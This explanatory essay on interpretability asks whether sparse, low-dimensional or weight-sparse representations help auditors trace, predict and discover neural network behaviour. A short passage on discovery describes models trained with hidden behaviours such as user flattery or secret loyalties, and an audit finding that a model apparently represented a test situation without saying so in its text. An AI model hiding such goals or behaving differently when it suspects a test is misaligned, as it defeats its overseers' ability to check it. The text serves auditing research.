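# Whether sparse or low-dimensional representations make neural networks easier to audit

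## What auditing a neural network involves

Auditing a neural network means investigating what a trained model does and why, including behaviour that its developers did not intend or do not know about. Audits are needed because developers do not write a network's behaviour line by line. They choose an architecture, and a training procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the training data. Someone who has the model can read every weight and record every intermediate number it computes, but these numbers are unlabelled and there are a great many of them. One proposed remedy is to restrict the model, or the description of it, so that the computation uses few weights, few active units or few dimensions.

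### From input to output

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 outputs 5 for the inputs 3 and 1, and 0 for the inputs 1 and 3. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the neuron's output, called its activation, varies with the input. Researchers also use "activation" for the vector of these outputs across a layer.

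Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes the vector as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers contain the neurons and work on each token's vector separately. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's.

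In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) found an example small enough to follow from end to end. They trained small transformers on Python code, where quoted text can start with a single or double quotation mark but must end with the same kind. Their model chooses the closing mark as follows.

1. The token with the opening quotation mark enters as a vector. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to it. One has a positive activation for either sort of mark; the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
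2. Both results go into the residual stream at that token's position.
3. In layer 10, an attention head (one of the units that make up an attention layer) compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, and copies a "value" from wherever the two match. The output of the first neuron supplies the key, so the match falls on the opening mark. The output of the second supplies the value.
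4. The copied number, positive or negative, tips the prediction towards the right closing mark.

The whole path has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node here is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream, and an edge is one nonzero weight. The path is this short because Gao and colleagues forced almost all the weights to zero during training. In an ordinary, dense model, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each of those neurons would connect to everything around it.

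### Tracing, prediction and discovery

People who audit models have at least three distinct goals. The most modest is to trace a particular output back to its causes, as in the quotation mark example.

Prediction requires more, because the auditor wants to know how the model will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. In another task from the same study, the model had to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was inside another list. Gao and colleagues found that the model determines nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so they expected the model to fail on long lists, and it did. This is good evidence for the averaging rule, because they used the rule to predict the failure before testing for it.

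Explaining individual outputs is not enough for this kind of knowledge. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) distinguishes explaining a model's behavior on a specific example from reasoning about the model more broadly. Olah, Turner and Conerly suspect that spurious connections between features may be the main obstacle to broader reasoning, and they note that Anthropic designed its method for explaining single examples largely to avoid those connections. A tool can therefore explain single examples well partly because it avoids the connections that may make a model's behavior hard to predict.

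Discovery means finding behaviour that nobody thought to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or holding a secret geopolitical loyalty. The auditor starts without knowing which behaviour a model has, and asking the model does not reveal it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into English sentences. Anthropic used it in a real audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's activations apparently represented the situation as a test, though its text did not mention this.

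A method can do well on one of these and be useless for another. To find the quotation-mark path, Gao and colleagues first had to write down the task, one of 20 they built by hand, and then delete parts of the model until only the smallest working set remained. This method is excellent for tracing and helps with prediction, but it cannot find a behaviour that nobody wrote a task for. They hope that paths this sparse will one day be readable without any task. By contrast, the automated investigator that Sheshadri and colleagues built reliably discovered flattery and self-promotion just by chatting with the models, without any tracing. Only a test of discovery can show whether a representation that makes outputs easy to trace also helps an auditor find more.

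Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability research to understand instances of misaligned behaviour, catch such behaviour as it happens, and anticipate how training will shape later models.

### Why activations have to come apart

An auditor cannot test a large neural network on enough inputs to avoid looking inside it. The researcher Chris Olah explains in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) that the volume of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so no feasible set of tests comes close to covering it. He argues that considering only realistic inputs, an idea that once appealed to him, does not solve the problem. Those inputs fill a far smaller region, but it still has a great many dimensions, because an arbitrary object could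 come into the frame of any photograph from any side. Researchers can avoid the problem by studying toy networks or only the neighbourhood of one input, but neither approach lets them understand a large model as a whole.

Programmers who reverse engineer compiled software also face an input space too large to inspect point by point, but they often succeed because the code is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's weights are also a finite description, but each weight only describes how one activation affects another. Reading the weights therefore requires understanding the activations first, just as understanding y = x + 5 requires knowing what x and y stand for. The activations are themselves vectors in a space too large to inspect point by point. Programmers solve this problem for a computer's memory by dividing it into variables that they can understand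 one at a time. Olah concludes that activations must also be divided into "independently understandable pieces".

The argument applies most strongly to prediction. An auditor who wants to trace one output can stay close to one input and may not need a general way to divide up the activations. The argument also concerns only what understanding would require. It does not establish that a given network contains such pieces, since nobody put variables into the network the way programmers put them into software. Nor does it establish whether the pieces are neurons or something else, or how many there should be.

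### Features, superposition and circuits

Such a piece is usually called a feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents, often as a direction in activation space. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and the simplest case is a single neuron. Olah concedes that it is hard to define a feature satisfactorily. Defining it as any property that people can name excludes properties they do not understand, while defining it as any function of the input makes "car or cat" as good a feature as "car". He leans towards defining features as the independent units that a representation divides into, which is vaguer but allows for concepts unfamiliar to people.

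*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reported a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections that no one can consider separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists polysemanticity as one of three observations that drove researchers away from neurons. The other two were signs that representations change from layer to layer and that facts are spread over many neurons.

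The best-known explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines as representing more features than there are dimensions, in directions that overlap slightly. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, one as equal activations on both neurons and the other as equal and opposite activations. Each neuron responds to both features, but there are only as many features as dimensions, and a rotation separates them perfectly. With superposition, no rotation can do that, because there are more features than dimensions.

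Researchers disagree about how much superposition real models contain. The original example in *Zoom In* was a car feature that seemed to be spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Nick Cammarata, who found it with Olah, now thinks they misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that if the network were storing cars there, a later neuron should pick the combination out again, and none does. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The stream is more crowded. Elhage and colleagues estimate that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model about 100 neurons have written to the stream for every dimension in it.

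A circuit is a subset of a network's units, with the connections between them, that is supposed to carry out one behaviour. The usual test is ablation, replacing an activation or a weight with zero or an average to see what changes. When Gao and colleagues froze every node outside a circuit at its average value over the training data, the model still did the task. When they froze only the circuit's own nodes, performance collapsed. The circuit was therefore both sufficient and necessary on those tasks. The aim is to establish faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the computation that the full model performs. Ablation provides evidence of faithfulness but does not fully establish it, because the intact model never runs with most of its nodes frozen.

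### Few weights, few active units, few dimensions

People use "sparse" and "low-dimensional" loosely, but the words refer to quite different restrictions. Two fully connected layers of 1,000 units each have a million weights between them.

In a layer of 1,000 units with a million incoming weights, weight sparsity means that most of the weights are exactly zero, whatever the input. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, roughly the level of the sparsest models that Gao and colleagues trained, each unit has one incoming connection on average, though all 1,000 units may still be active at once. Under activation sparsity, most units are inactive on any given input. Perhaps 20 are active on one input and a different 20 on the next, while all million weights may be nonzero. A bottleneck reduces the layer itself to 20 units, all of which may be active on every input. Twenty active units out of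 1,000 can carry far more information than a 20-unit bottleneck, because there are over 10⁴¹ ways to choose which 20 are active.

A fourth term, circuit sparsity, means that most features have no connection to most other features. Weight sparsity produces circuit sparsity automatically if the model's neurons and residual-stream entries are counted as its features. It also guarantees that no weak, spurious connections remain, though training takes far more compute. Activation sparsity guarantees neither, because features that are rarely active can still connect to nearly every other feature. The two restrictions can be combined. Gao and colleagues limited the number of nonzero weights and also kept only about one in four activations nonzero at each node location. Mixture-of-experts models, which engineers often call sparse because they use only some of their blocks for each token, are dense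 in the sense that matters here, since almost all their weights are nonzero.

A sparse code usually has more dimensions than the vector it replaces. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes a sparse code for the language model GPT-2 Small with 49,152 features per layer, 64 times the 768 dimensions of the model's residual stream. Olah, Turner and Conerly mention codes with tens of millions of features at Anthropic and worry that billions may be necessary. A sparse code keeps few units active by having many available, while a bottleneck has few units in total, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A sparse code's size is a bigger problem for prediction than for tracing one output, which involves only the features active on that input. Prediction also requires the connections between features, and two layers of 49,152 features have about 2.4 billion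 possible connections.

### Four views

Some researchers, most prominently Gao and colleagues, would train networks with nearly all their weights at zero, so that the connections are few enough to follow. Others would limit the network to a few dimensions, arguing that real data vary in far fewer independent directions than there are numbers in each data point. A third approach leaves the dense network unchanged and trains a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to translate the dense network's activations into a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. By contrast with all three, Cammarata, Tigges, Kowal and their colleagues at Goodfire argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) that ordinary neurons are already readable and need no restriction or translation.

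Researchers disagree about whether explanations based on sparse or low-dimensional representations accurately describe the model, whether models restricted to such representations better withstand small, deliberate changes to their input, and whether auditors find more with these methods.

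## How high-dimensional spaces hide signal and cause brittleness

An auditor who inspects a layer of activations works in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. With that many dimensions, real patterns become hard to tell from coincidences, and changes that are each too small to notice can add up to a large change in the output.

### Distances become nearly equal

Closeness between vectors carries less information in many dimensions. This matters because researchers often treat closeness as a sign of shared meaning, so that two sentences whose vectors lie close together probably concern similar things. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, derives this loss of information for points whose coordinates are independent random numbers. The squared distance between two such points is a sum of d terms, one per coordinate.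 If the terms have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the sum is about dμ, so the distance is about √(dμ). The sum varies by about σ√d, so the distance varies by about σ/(2√μ), which does not depend on d. The spread as a share of the distance therefore shrinks as 1/√d.

If each coordinate follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the average distance between two random points is about 2.3 in three dimensions, 39 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream, and 141 in 10,000 dimensions. The spread of those distances stays at about 1, so in 10,000 dimensions almost all points are nearly the same distance apart. Lopez Fune adds that a small error in one vector can then change which neighbour is nearest, because the two nearest candidates differ in distance by less than the error.

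Irrelevant features add noise that can hide the signal. Fan, Han and Liu (2013), in *Challenges of Big Data Analysis*, consider two classes of data with 1,000 features. Only ten of the features differ between the classes, each by three standard deviations. Those ten add 90 to the average squared distance between members of different classes. With only the ten useful features, squared distances within a class vary by about 9, so a gap of 90 is obvious. With all 1,000 features they vary by about 89, so the gap is about the same size as this variation. When Fan, Han and Liu plotted 100 examples of each class, the classes separated well with the best 2 features and with 40, but by 200 the accumulated noise outweighed the signal.

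The nearest neighbour can still be meaningful when distances are nearly equal. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) reports simulations in which the relative difference between the nearest and farthest points goes to zero, yet the point nearest to a noisy point is still very likely its true neighbour. Noise adds an amount proportional to the number of dimensions, d, to every squared distance, but that amount varies between pairs by only about √d. In 10,000 dimensions, for example, noise might add 20,000 to each squared distance but vary by only a few hundred, so a real difference of 1,000 would still stand out. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) reports that distances also concentrate more slowly when the dimensions depend on one another, and that under some conditions vectors with fewer nonzero entries keep more contrast between near and far points.

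### Too few examples to cover the space

Volume grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which rules out exhaustive testing and also prevents training data from covering the space. With ten intervals along each axis, a 100-dimensional space has 10¹⁰⁰ cells. Neighbourhoods also stop being local. If data are spread evenly over a cube in 100 dimensions, a smaller cube that holds 1% of them must have sides about 95% as long as the full cube's.

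Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2018), in *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence*, apply this to photographs. If a function changes by at most L per unit of distance and the learner tolerates an error of ε, the number of examples needed to approximate any such function in N dimensions grows as (L/ε)^N. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has about 195,000 dimensions, yet image classifiers typically learn well from a few million examples. This would be impossible if photographs spread through all 195,000 dimensions.

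### The largest chance correlation

Suppose an auditor has n = 200 prompts, and the model answered half of them honestly and half dishonestly. The auditor wants to know which of d = 10,000 features track honesty, but none of them does. Each feature will still correlate slightly with the labels by chance, because the sample is finite. We can derive the size of the largest correlation in three steps.

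1. For one irrelevant feature, the correlation r varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.07 here. In 95% of samples it lies between −0.14 and 0.14. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives the exact distribution for normally distributed data: r² follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 2)/2.
2. The probability that r exceeds some value t in either direction falls off roughly as e^(−nt²/2), like the tail of a bell curve.
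3. Among d features, about d × e^(−nt²/2) will therefore exceed t. The largest correlation lies near the value of t at which this number equals one. Solving for t gives √(2 ln d / n).

The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2, so the result is √(18.4/200), or about 0.30. This is slightly too high. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) shows that n times the largest r² lies close to 2 ln d − ln ln d when the features are independent, which gives 0.28. If the auditor had chosen a single feature in advance, a correlation of 0.28 would be strong evidence, since chance produces one that large less than once in 10,000 tries. But here, the best of 10,000 irrelevant features can be expected to reach 0.28 by chance. A real feature with a correlation of 0.25 would not stand out, because on average three or four irrelevant ones would have higher correlations.

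The number of features matters much less than the number of prompts because it enters the formula only through its logarithm. With 200 prompts, going from 10,000 features to a million raises the largest chance correlation from 0.30 to 0.37. Using about 1,850 prompts with the original 10,000 features lowers it to 0.10.

Combinations of features can mislead more than single features. Fan, Han and Liu simulated 60 examples of 6,400 unrelated variables and found that the best combination of four could be practically indistinguishable from a variable unrelated to all of them. Fan, Shao and Zhou examined 47,292 measurements of gene activity from each of 90 people. A standard selection method picked 25 measurements to predict the activity of another gene, and the fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones. Even if every measurement were irrelevant, the best single one could be expected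 to reach almost 0.5 by chance. They argue that the 0.92 should be compared with the best fit that any 25 of the 47,292 could achieve if none were related to the target.

### Searching activations for a direction

An auditor looking for the direction that represents honesty, deception or awareness of being tested has the same problem. With 200 prompts, the largest chance correlation is about 0.26 among the 768 entries of GPT-2 Small's residual stream and about 0.33 among the sparse code's 49,152 features per layer. A sparse code may make each candidate easier to understand, but it also gives the auditor more candidates that could correlate by chance. The 0.33 figure is rough, because Fan, Shao and Zhou warn that the formula is sensitive to variables with occasional extreme values, and a feature that is zero on most inputs and large on a few may well be such a variable.

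The auditor may also search over weighted combinations of entries instead of single ones. A linear probe does this by fitting one weight per entry so that the weighted sum predicts a label. With 768 weights and 200 examples, a probe can almost always fit even random labels perfectly. High accuracy on those 200 examples therefore doesn't show that the probe has found a real pattern, so the auditor has to test it on new examples.

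*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 researchers deliberately repeated the mistake with BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review was positive. Although the randomized network had learned nothing, some correlations passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

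Standard corrections remove these false findings, and the simplest divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 10,000 tests and 200 examples, a correlation must then reach about 0.32 to pass, just above the largest that chance is likely to produce. But the correction also rejects the real feature, which has a correlation of 0.25.

The paper also found that probes trained on a randomised BERT predict sentiment better than guessing, even on new sentences, and no such correction removes this effect. The words themselves carry information about sentiment, and some of it survives the random layers. The researchers therefore propose comparing the trained network with randomised copies of itself, and they used 100 copies. On 1,000 sentences, sentiment probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from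 the random copies. For probes that predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the copies. An auditor who compared these probes only with guessing would have credited the model with computing something that was already present in its input.

### Random directions are nearly orthogonal

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It equals their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. For two random vectors with d entries of typical size 1, the dot product is a sum of d positive and negative terms that mostly cancel, which leaves about √d. Each vector has length about √d, so the product of their lengths is about d. The cosine is therefore typically about 1/√d, which is 0.036 in 768 dimensions.

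The correlation between two variables over n examples is the cosine between their two vectors of n values, after subtracting each variable's mean. The formula for the largest chance correlation therefore also applies to the largest cosine between a given direction and a set of random ones. Among 49,152 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to any given direction has a cosine of only about 0.17 with it.

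Superposition depends on this spare room and works only while few features are active at once. Suppose a layer stores features in random directions and 20 of them are active at equal strength. Reading another feature then picks up interference of about √20 × 0.036, or 0.16, compared with a signal of 1 when that feature is active. With 768 active, the interference is as large as the signal.

A cosine near zero gives an auditor little evidence that two features are unrelated, because nearly any two directions in a high-dimensional space would give the same result. A cosine of 0.2, though small, is more than five times the typical chance value in 768 dimensions. Activations from trained models need a further check because they often share a common offset, which makes all their cosines larger. Lopez Fune removes this offset by subtracting the average before comparing.

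### Many small changes add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the model get it wrong. The simplest case is a model that computes one score by multiplying each of its d inputs by a weight and adding the results. Suppose each weight is either 1/√d or −1/√d. If the inputs are independent and each varies by about 1, the score also varies by about 1, however many inputs there are.

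An attacker who can change each input by at most ε moves the score most by raising the inputs with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights, so that every change pushes the score the same way. Each change contributes ε/√d, and there are d of them, so the score moves by d × ε/√d = ε√d. If the changes had random signs instead, most would cancel and the score would move by only about ε, which is smaller by a factor of √d.

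When ε is 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image with brightness values from 0 to 1, the effect of the attack depends on the size of the image. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so the attack can move the score by 28/255, or about 0.11, which is a small fraction of the score's normal variation. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the attack can move the score by 388/255, or about 1.5. This exceeds the normal variation, though nobody could see the change in the picture.

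*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) examined whether the result holds in real networks, which have many layers. The paper studied the gradient, the list of numbers that shows how fast the model's error changes as each input changes. A small attack of the kind above increases the error by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier predicted that this increase would grow in proportion to d, but they overlooked that weights shrink as the number of inputs grows.

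Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, before training, the sum grows as √d in a wide class of networks, whatever their depth, width or arrangement of layers. Engineers set the variance of a neuron's starting weights in inverse proportion to its number of inputs, which keeps activations from exploding or dying out from layer to layer. A wider layer therefore offers more paths from an input to the output, but each path is weaker, and the two effects cancel exactly. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did not prove the result for networks with residual connections, which include transformers, but they expect the same principles to apply. Layers that average neighbouring values make the gradients smaller.

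Training could have changed this, so they tested it. They enlarged the 32-by-32 photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained separate networks at each size. After ordinary training, the gradients still grew as √d, and vulnerability grew with them. They then trained networks on attacked images, which they show is approximately the same as penalising large gradients. As they strengthened this regularisation, the dependence on dimension weakened and then disappeared, and networks for all four sizes had the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. Accuracy hardly fell until about the point where the dependence disappeared.

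Copying pixels adds inputs without adding information, and a network that averaged the copies would be no more vulnerable than one trained on the original images. Vulnerability therefore grew because of how the networks were built and trained, not because the data made it unavoidable.

### Real images at four resolutions

Copied pixels are artificial, however, and larger photographs normally contain more detail. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. The images came from three datasets, with 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes (VegSeed), 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes (Food-30), and 17,411 AI-generated images that the network had to match to one of ten image generators (ResynthDB). For each dataset and size, they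 trained four kinds of network, once without a defence and once with each of three defences, for a total of 192 networks.

They then attacked each network in small steps, stopping as soon as it made a mistake, and recorded the mean squared change to the pixel values. Their main measure is the mean squared change needed to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this measure for the most robust network at each size. The last column converts it to a typical change per pixel value, in steps of 1/255.

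| Dataset | Squared change, 64×64 | Squared change, 400×400 | Reduction | Typical change in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 15-fold | 6.6 → 1.7 |
| Food-30 | 3.15 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.66 × 10⁻⁵ | 6-fold | 4.5 → 1.9 |
| ResynthDB | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.28 × 10⁻⁶ | 22-fold | 2.2 → 0.5 |

Larger images were easier to attack in every case. At the smallest size, forcing the network into one particular wrong class took about 3.5 to 3.8 times as much squared change as forcing it into any wrong class. At the largest size, this ratio fell below 3 on two of the datasets and rose slightly on ResynthDB.

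The effect is weaker than the √d rule predicts. Going from 64 to 400 pixels a side multiplies the number of inputs by 39, so the typical change needed should fall by a factor of √39, or about 6. It fell by a factor of 2.4 to 4.7. A smaller effect is not surprising, because the networks in the table all had defences, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found that training against attacks weakens the dependence on dimension.

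Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that adversarial examples follow from geometry alone. Earlier theorems show that if each class of images spreads smoothly over a high-dimensional cube, then for any classifier, nearly every image lies close to one that the classifier puts in a different class. Real images do not spread like this. The researchers enclosed each class in the smallest box aligned with its main directions of variation. For the seed images, the geometric mean of the box's sides fell from about 0.45 at 32 by 32 pixels to about 0.05 at 96 by 96. With boxes this small, the theorem they examined no longer guarantees any adversarial examples. The box sizes are rough estimates, because the researchers had to produce at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering a few hundred or a few thousand originals.

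The theorems therefore allow a robust classifier to exist, but the networks still became more vulnerable. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the main cause is high-dimensional geometry together with the distribution of real data, or the architecture of the networks. They do not cite the CIFAR-10 experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, which suggest that the cause is the architecture. Those experiments do not settle the question for real high-resolution images, where the extra pixels carry extra information. The trend persisted in defended networks, but it may still be avoidable. The 2026 study used only one recipe for training on attacked images and did not test whether changing its strength would remove the dependence.

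Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers in *It Is All About Data* and concluded that a robust model needs more training examples than one that is only accurate, and that the number rises with the dimension of the data. They also note that most of this research tests only on images. The arithmetic does not transfer directly to text, because a word, unlike a pixel value, cannot be changed by a small amount such as 1/255.

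### Natural data vary in few directions

The calculations above, which make learning in high dimensions look hopeless, mostly assume that data vary independently in every dimension. Photographs of an object on a turntable may each contain 150,528 numbers, but if only the angle changes, they all lie along one curve. Their intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which they vary, is one. Bortolussi and Sanguinetti argue that natural data must generally have a low intrinsic dimension, because otherwise networks could not learn from so few examples. They infer this from the success of learning rather than from a measurement. The shrinking boxes around image classes are consistent with a low intrinsic dimension but do not prove it, because even a very thin box still has all its dimensions.

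If they are right, some of the problems above become much milder. A learner has to cover only the region where the data lie. Distances also vary more relative to their average. For data that vary independently in 20 directions, the spread is about 16% of the average distance, compared with less than 3% for 768 directions. Chance correlations shrink less. If 10,000 features were copies of 100 independent ones, the largest chance correlation over 200 examples would fall only from 0.30 to 0.21.

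When data have low intrinsic dimension, a network's behavior away from the data can also be arbitrary. Bortolussi and Sanguinetti illustrate this with a linear classifier whose data vary in only M of N dimensions, where M is much smaller than N. Training determines the classifier's response along those M directions. Its response along the remaining N − M directions does not affect its output for any training example, so Bortolussi and Sanguinetti treat that response as essentially random. An attacker can then change the prediction by moving an input away from the data along many of these directions at once.

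How much freedom remains depends on training. In a linear classifier trained by the usual method, each update to the weights is a combination of training inputs, so it cannot change the weights along directions in which the inputs have no component. Weights that start at zero in those directions stay at zero and add no vulnerability, but weights that start at random keep their starting values, which leaves the attacker with nearly the full ε√N. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw signs of a similar effect in deep networks, where gradients were larger on test images than on training images by an amount that grew as √d. They suggest that networks may return to their initial gradients away from the training data.

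Bortolussi and Sanguinetti conclude that complex classifiers can work well only where they are also vulnerable. That seems too strong, because a penalty on large weights would shrink the weights on unused dimensions without changing any prediction on the data. Removing those dimensions altogether may or may not also help. Without either change, an auditor who tests a model only on natural inputs will learn almost nothing about its behaviour along these dimensions, because natural inputs hardly vary along them.

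## The case for training networks to be sparse

An auditor has to take a trained network as it is, but its developers can choose an architecture and a training procedure that make it easier to interpret. Advocates of sparse training argue that keeping concepts separate during training is easier than separating them afterwards. If each neuron can have only a few connections, or only a few neurons can be active at once, a network that spreads one concept over many neurons uses up capacity it needs for other concepts. Training should then favour neurons that each have a single function.

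### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried this at Anthropic by changing the nonlinear function in the MLP layers. The usual function, a smooth relative of the ReLU, treats each neuron separately. The softmax linear unit (SoLU) makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax raises e to the power of each entry and divides by the total, so the results add up to 1 and the largest entries account for nearly all of it. Multiplying each entry by its softmax value turns the vector (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature stored in a single neuron, as (4, 0, 0, 0), stays almost unchanged, but a feature spread evenly over four neurons, as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size.

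On its own, this change made models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, an operation that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. Their models then performed like ordinary models within 5% of their size, at every size up to 50 billion parameters.

Researchers measured interpretability by examining 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron reading passages that activated it strongly, and judged whether one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

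The LayerNorm enlarges any vector that is small overall, so it can restore a spread-out feature that SoLU has suppressed. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. Elhage and colleagues therefore suspected that SoLU made some features easier to read while hiding others, which might now be harder to study than in an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could miss features without realizing it. The researchers also lost confidence in their measure, because a neuron that has one meaning when strongly active may have several when weakly active.

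Later methods avoid this particular hiding place by setting weights or activations to exactly zero, which no rescaling can reverse.

### Keeping only the largest weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied the restriction to the weights. They hypothesize that a dense network approximates a much larger sparse network, and they would rather train the sparse one directly. They worry that when a method first translates a dense network's activations into a learned dictionary, the resulting circuits may partly reflect the dictionary. A circuit in a weight-sparse model consists of the model's own neurons and weights.

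Their training procedure adds one operation to the usual loop:

1. The optimiser computes an update for every weight, including those that are currently zero.
2. After the update, the procedure keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction.
3. The fraction starts at 100% and falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models it ends at about one weight in 1,000.

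Since zero weights still receive updates, a lost connection can return if its update is large enough. Where possible, the procedure also leaves each neuron at least four nonzero weights, because a neuron without connections is useless and may never recover.

Most of the models had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 entries, and were trained on Python code written by larger language models. Gao and colleagues also gave them a dense table for predicting each token from the one before it, so the sparse weights don't need to store common word pairs. The table is easy to understand even though it is dense.

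Making a model sparser at a fixed total size gave it smaller circuits but worse predictions. Gao and colleagues could improve both by adding weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed. The larger model has more places to put the same number of connections, and fewer connections per neuron. This is the most encouraging result for advocates of sparse training because it suggests that a capable model can have small circuits if it is wide enough.

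### Pruning to a circuit

Gao and colleagues compared circuits on their 20 hand-built tasks, in each of which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one task, the model must follow a variable's name with ".add" if earlier code defined the variable as a set, or with "+=" if it defined the variable as a string.

For each task, the researchers attached an on-off switch to every node and trained the switches while leaving the weights unchanged. A node that is switched off stays at its average activation on every token of every prompt. The training penalised both wrong answers and the number of nodes left on. They then took the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. Guessing between the two possible continuations would give a loss of 0.69.

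Gao and colleagues used the same method to prune a dense model whose loss on its training data was similar to the sparse model's. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges. Counting edges is a much finer measure than counting whole attention heads or layers. But a small circuit can still be incomprehensible, and they treat size only as a proxy for how understandable a circuit is. They therefore worked through three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each.

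The cleanest circuit closes quotation marks and has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and the two channels of its attention head have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues think that someone could have found this circuit by following those connections, without starting from a task. Some but not all of its nodes kept a single meaning across all the training data.

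The other two circuits are less isolated. To track whether a variable is a set or a string, the model copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it. When the name comes up again, a later attention head finds the copied name and retrieves the type stored there. The channels involved have 100 connections to the rest of the network. The channels in the third circuit, which counts brackets, have 283, and parts that the researchers left out of their simplified description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily trace either circuit without knowing the task. Counting brackets is a very simple skill, so this is discouraging for auditors who hope to read an entire sparse model.

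### A failure on long lists

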